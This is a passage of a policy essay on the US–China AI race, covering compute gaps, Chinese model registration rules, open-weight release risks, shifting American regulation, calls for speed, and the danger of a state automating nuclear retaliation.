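The gap in computing power between American and Chinese developers looks wider than the gap in capability. Epoch estimates that training Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, the most among its estimates for Chinese models, and that Grok 4 took more than 30 times as many. But DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released nine months after Grok 4, scored almost three points higher with about a fiftieth of the computation. Chinese developers have evidently found methods that need less computation, some of which may come from studying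 the leaders' work.

Like laggards in other races, a government in China's position could back a long shot, in this case at superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), or compete for a different prize. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 supports that reading, since its main targets are for how widely people and businesses use AI. But a month later Alibaba's chief executive named superintelligence as the company's goal, and outsiders would have trouble detecting a secret state programme.

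Judging by its rules, China has also not abandoned caution to catch up. Since 2023, companies have had to register generative AI systems and, in many cases, pass a security assessment before offering them to the Chinese public. The assessments slow releases, but they deal largely with political and harmful content and do little to prevent a loss of control. None of the three Chinese companies in the table had published a framework for catastrophic risks. Together, these facts look more like inattention to a distant danger than a deliberate gamble.

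Open release is the strongest reason for concern. If Chinese open-weight models continue to trail by only about four months, anyone could soon download models with abilities that American companies and officials had judged too dangerous to release freely. This could cause harm even if the developer neither wins the race nor tries to.

The American government has moved both to limit AI regulation and to tighten it. A White House proposal would override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to the summary in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026). But the same administration restricted Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. In October 2026 its new Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on the risks of AI and ordered work on a system for reporting incidents, according to Hashim and Irwin. The United States therefore became somewhat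 stricter while it was ahead, mainly in response to what the newest models could do to computer security.

But the loudest arguments for moving fast have come from the leading country, the United States. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, which would match people at most mental tasks. In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called for measures to speed up American innovation and slow rival countries. The following month, Trump said that whoever wins AI wins, and that the United States was leading.

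Several theories predict this, but the theory that leaders play safe does not. Americans who believe China has closed the gap would feel pressure from a close pursuer, whether or not they are right. Enmity towards China would add to that pressure. Meta also has a commercial interest, since lighter regulation would help it against American rivals as much as Chinese ones.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* raises the possibility that a state losing ground would take risks with its armed forces rather than in AI development. For example, it might let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons because it feared that a rival's technology could destroy its missiles before anyone had time to respond. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system, which partly automated retaliation, is a precedent. Such a state could look cautious if judged only by its AI laboratories, even though it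 had accepted a much greater danger.
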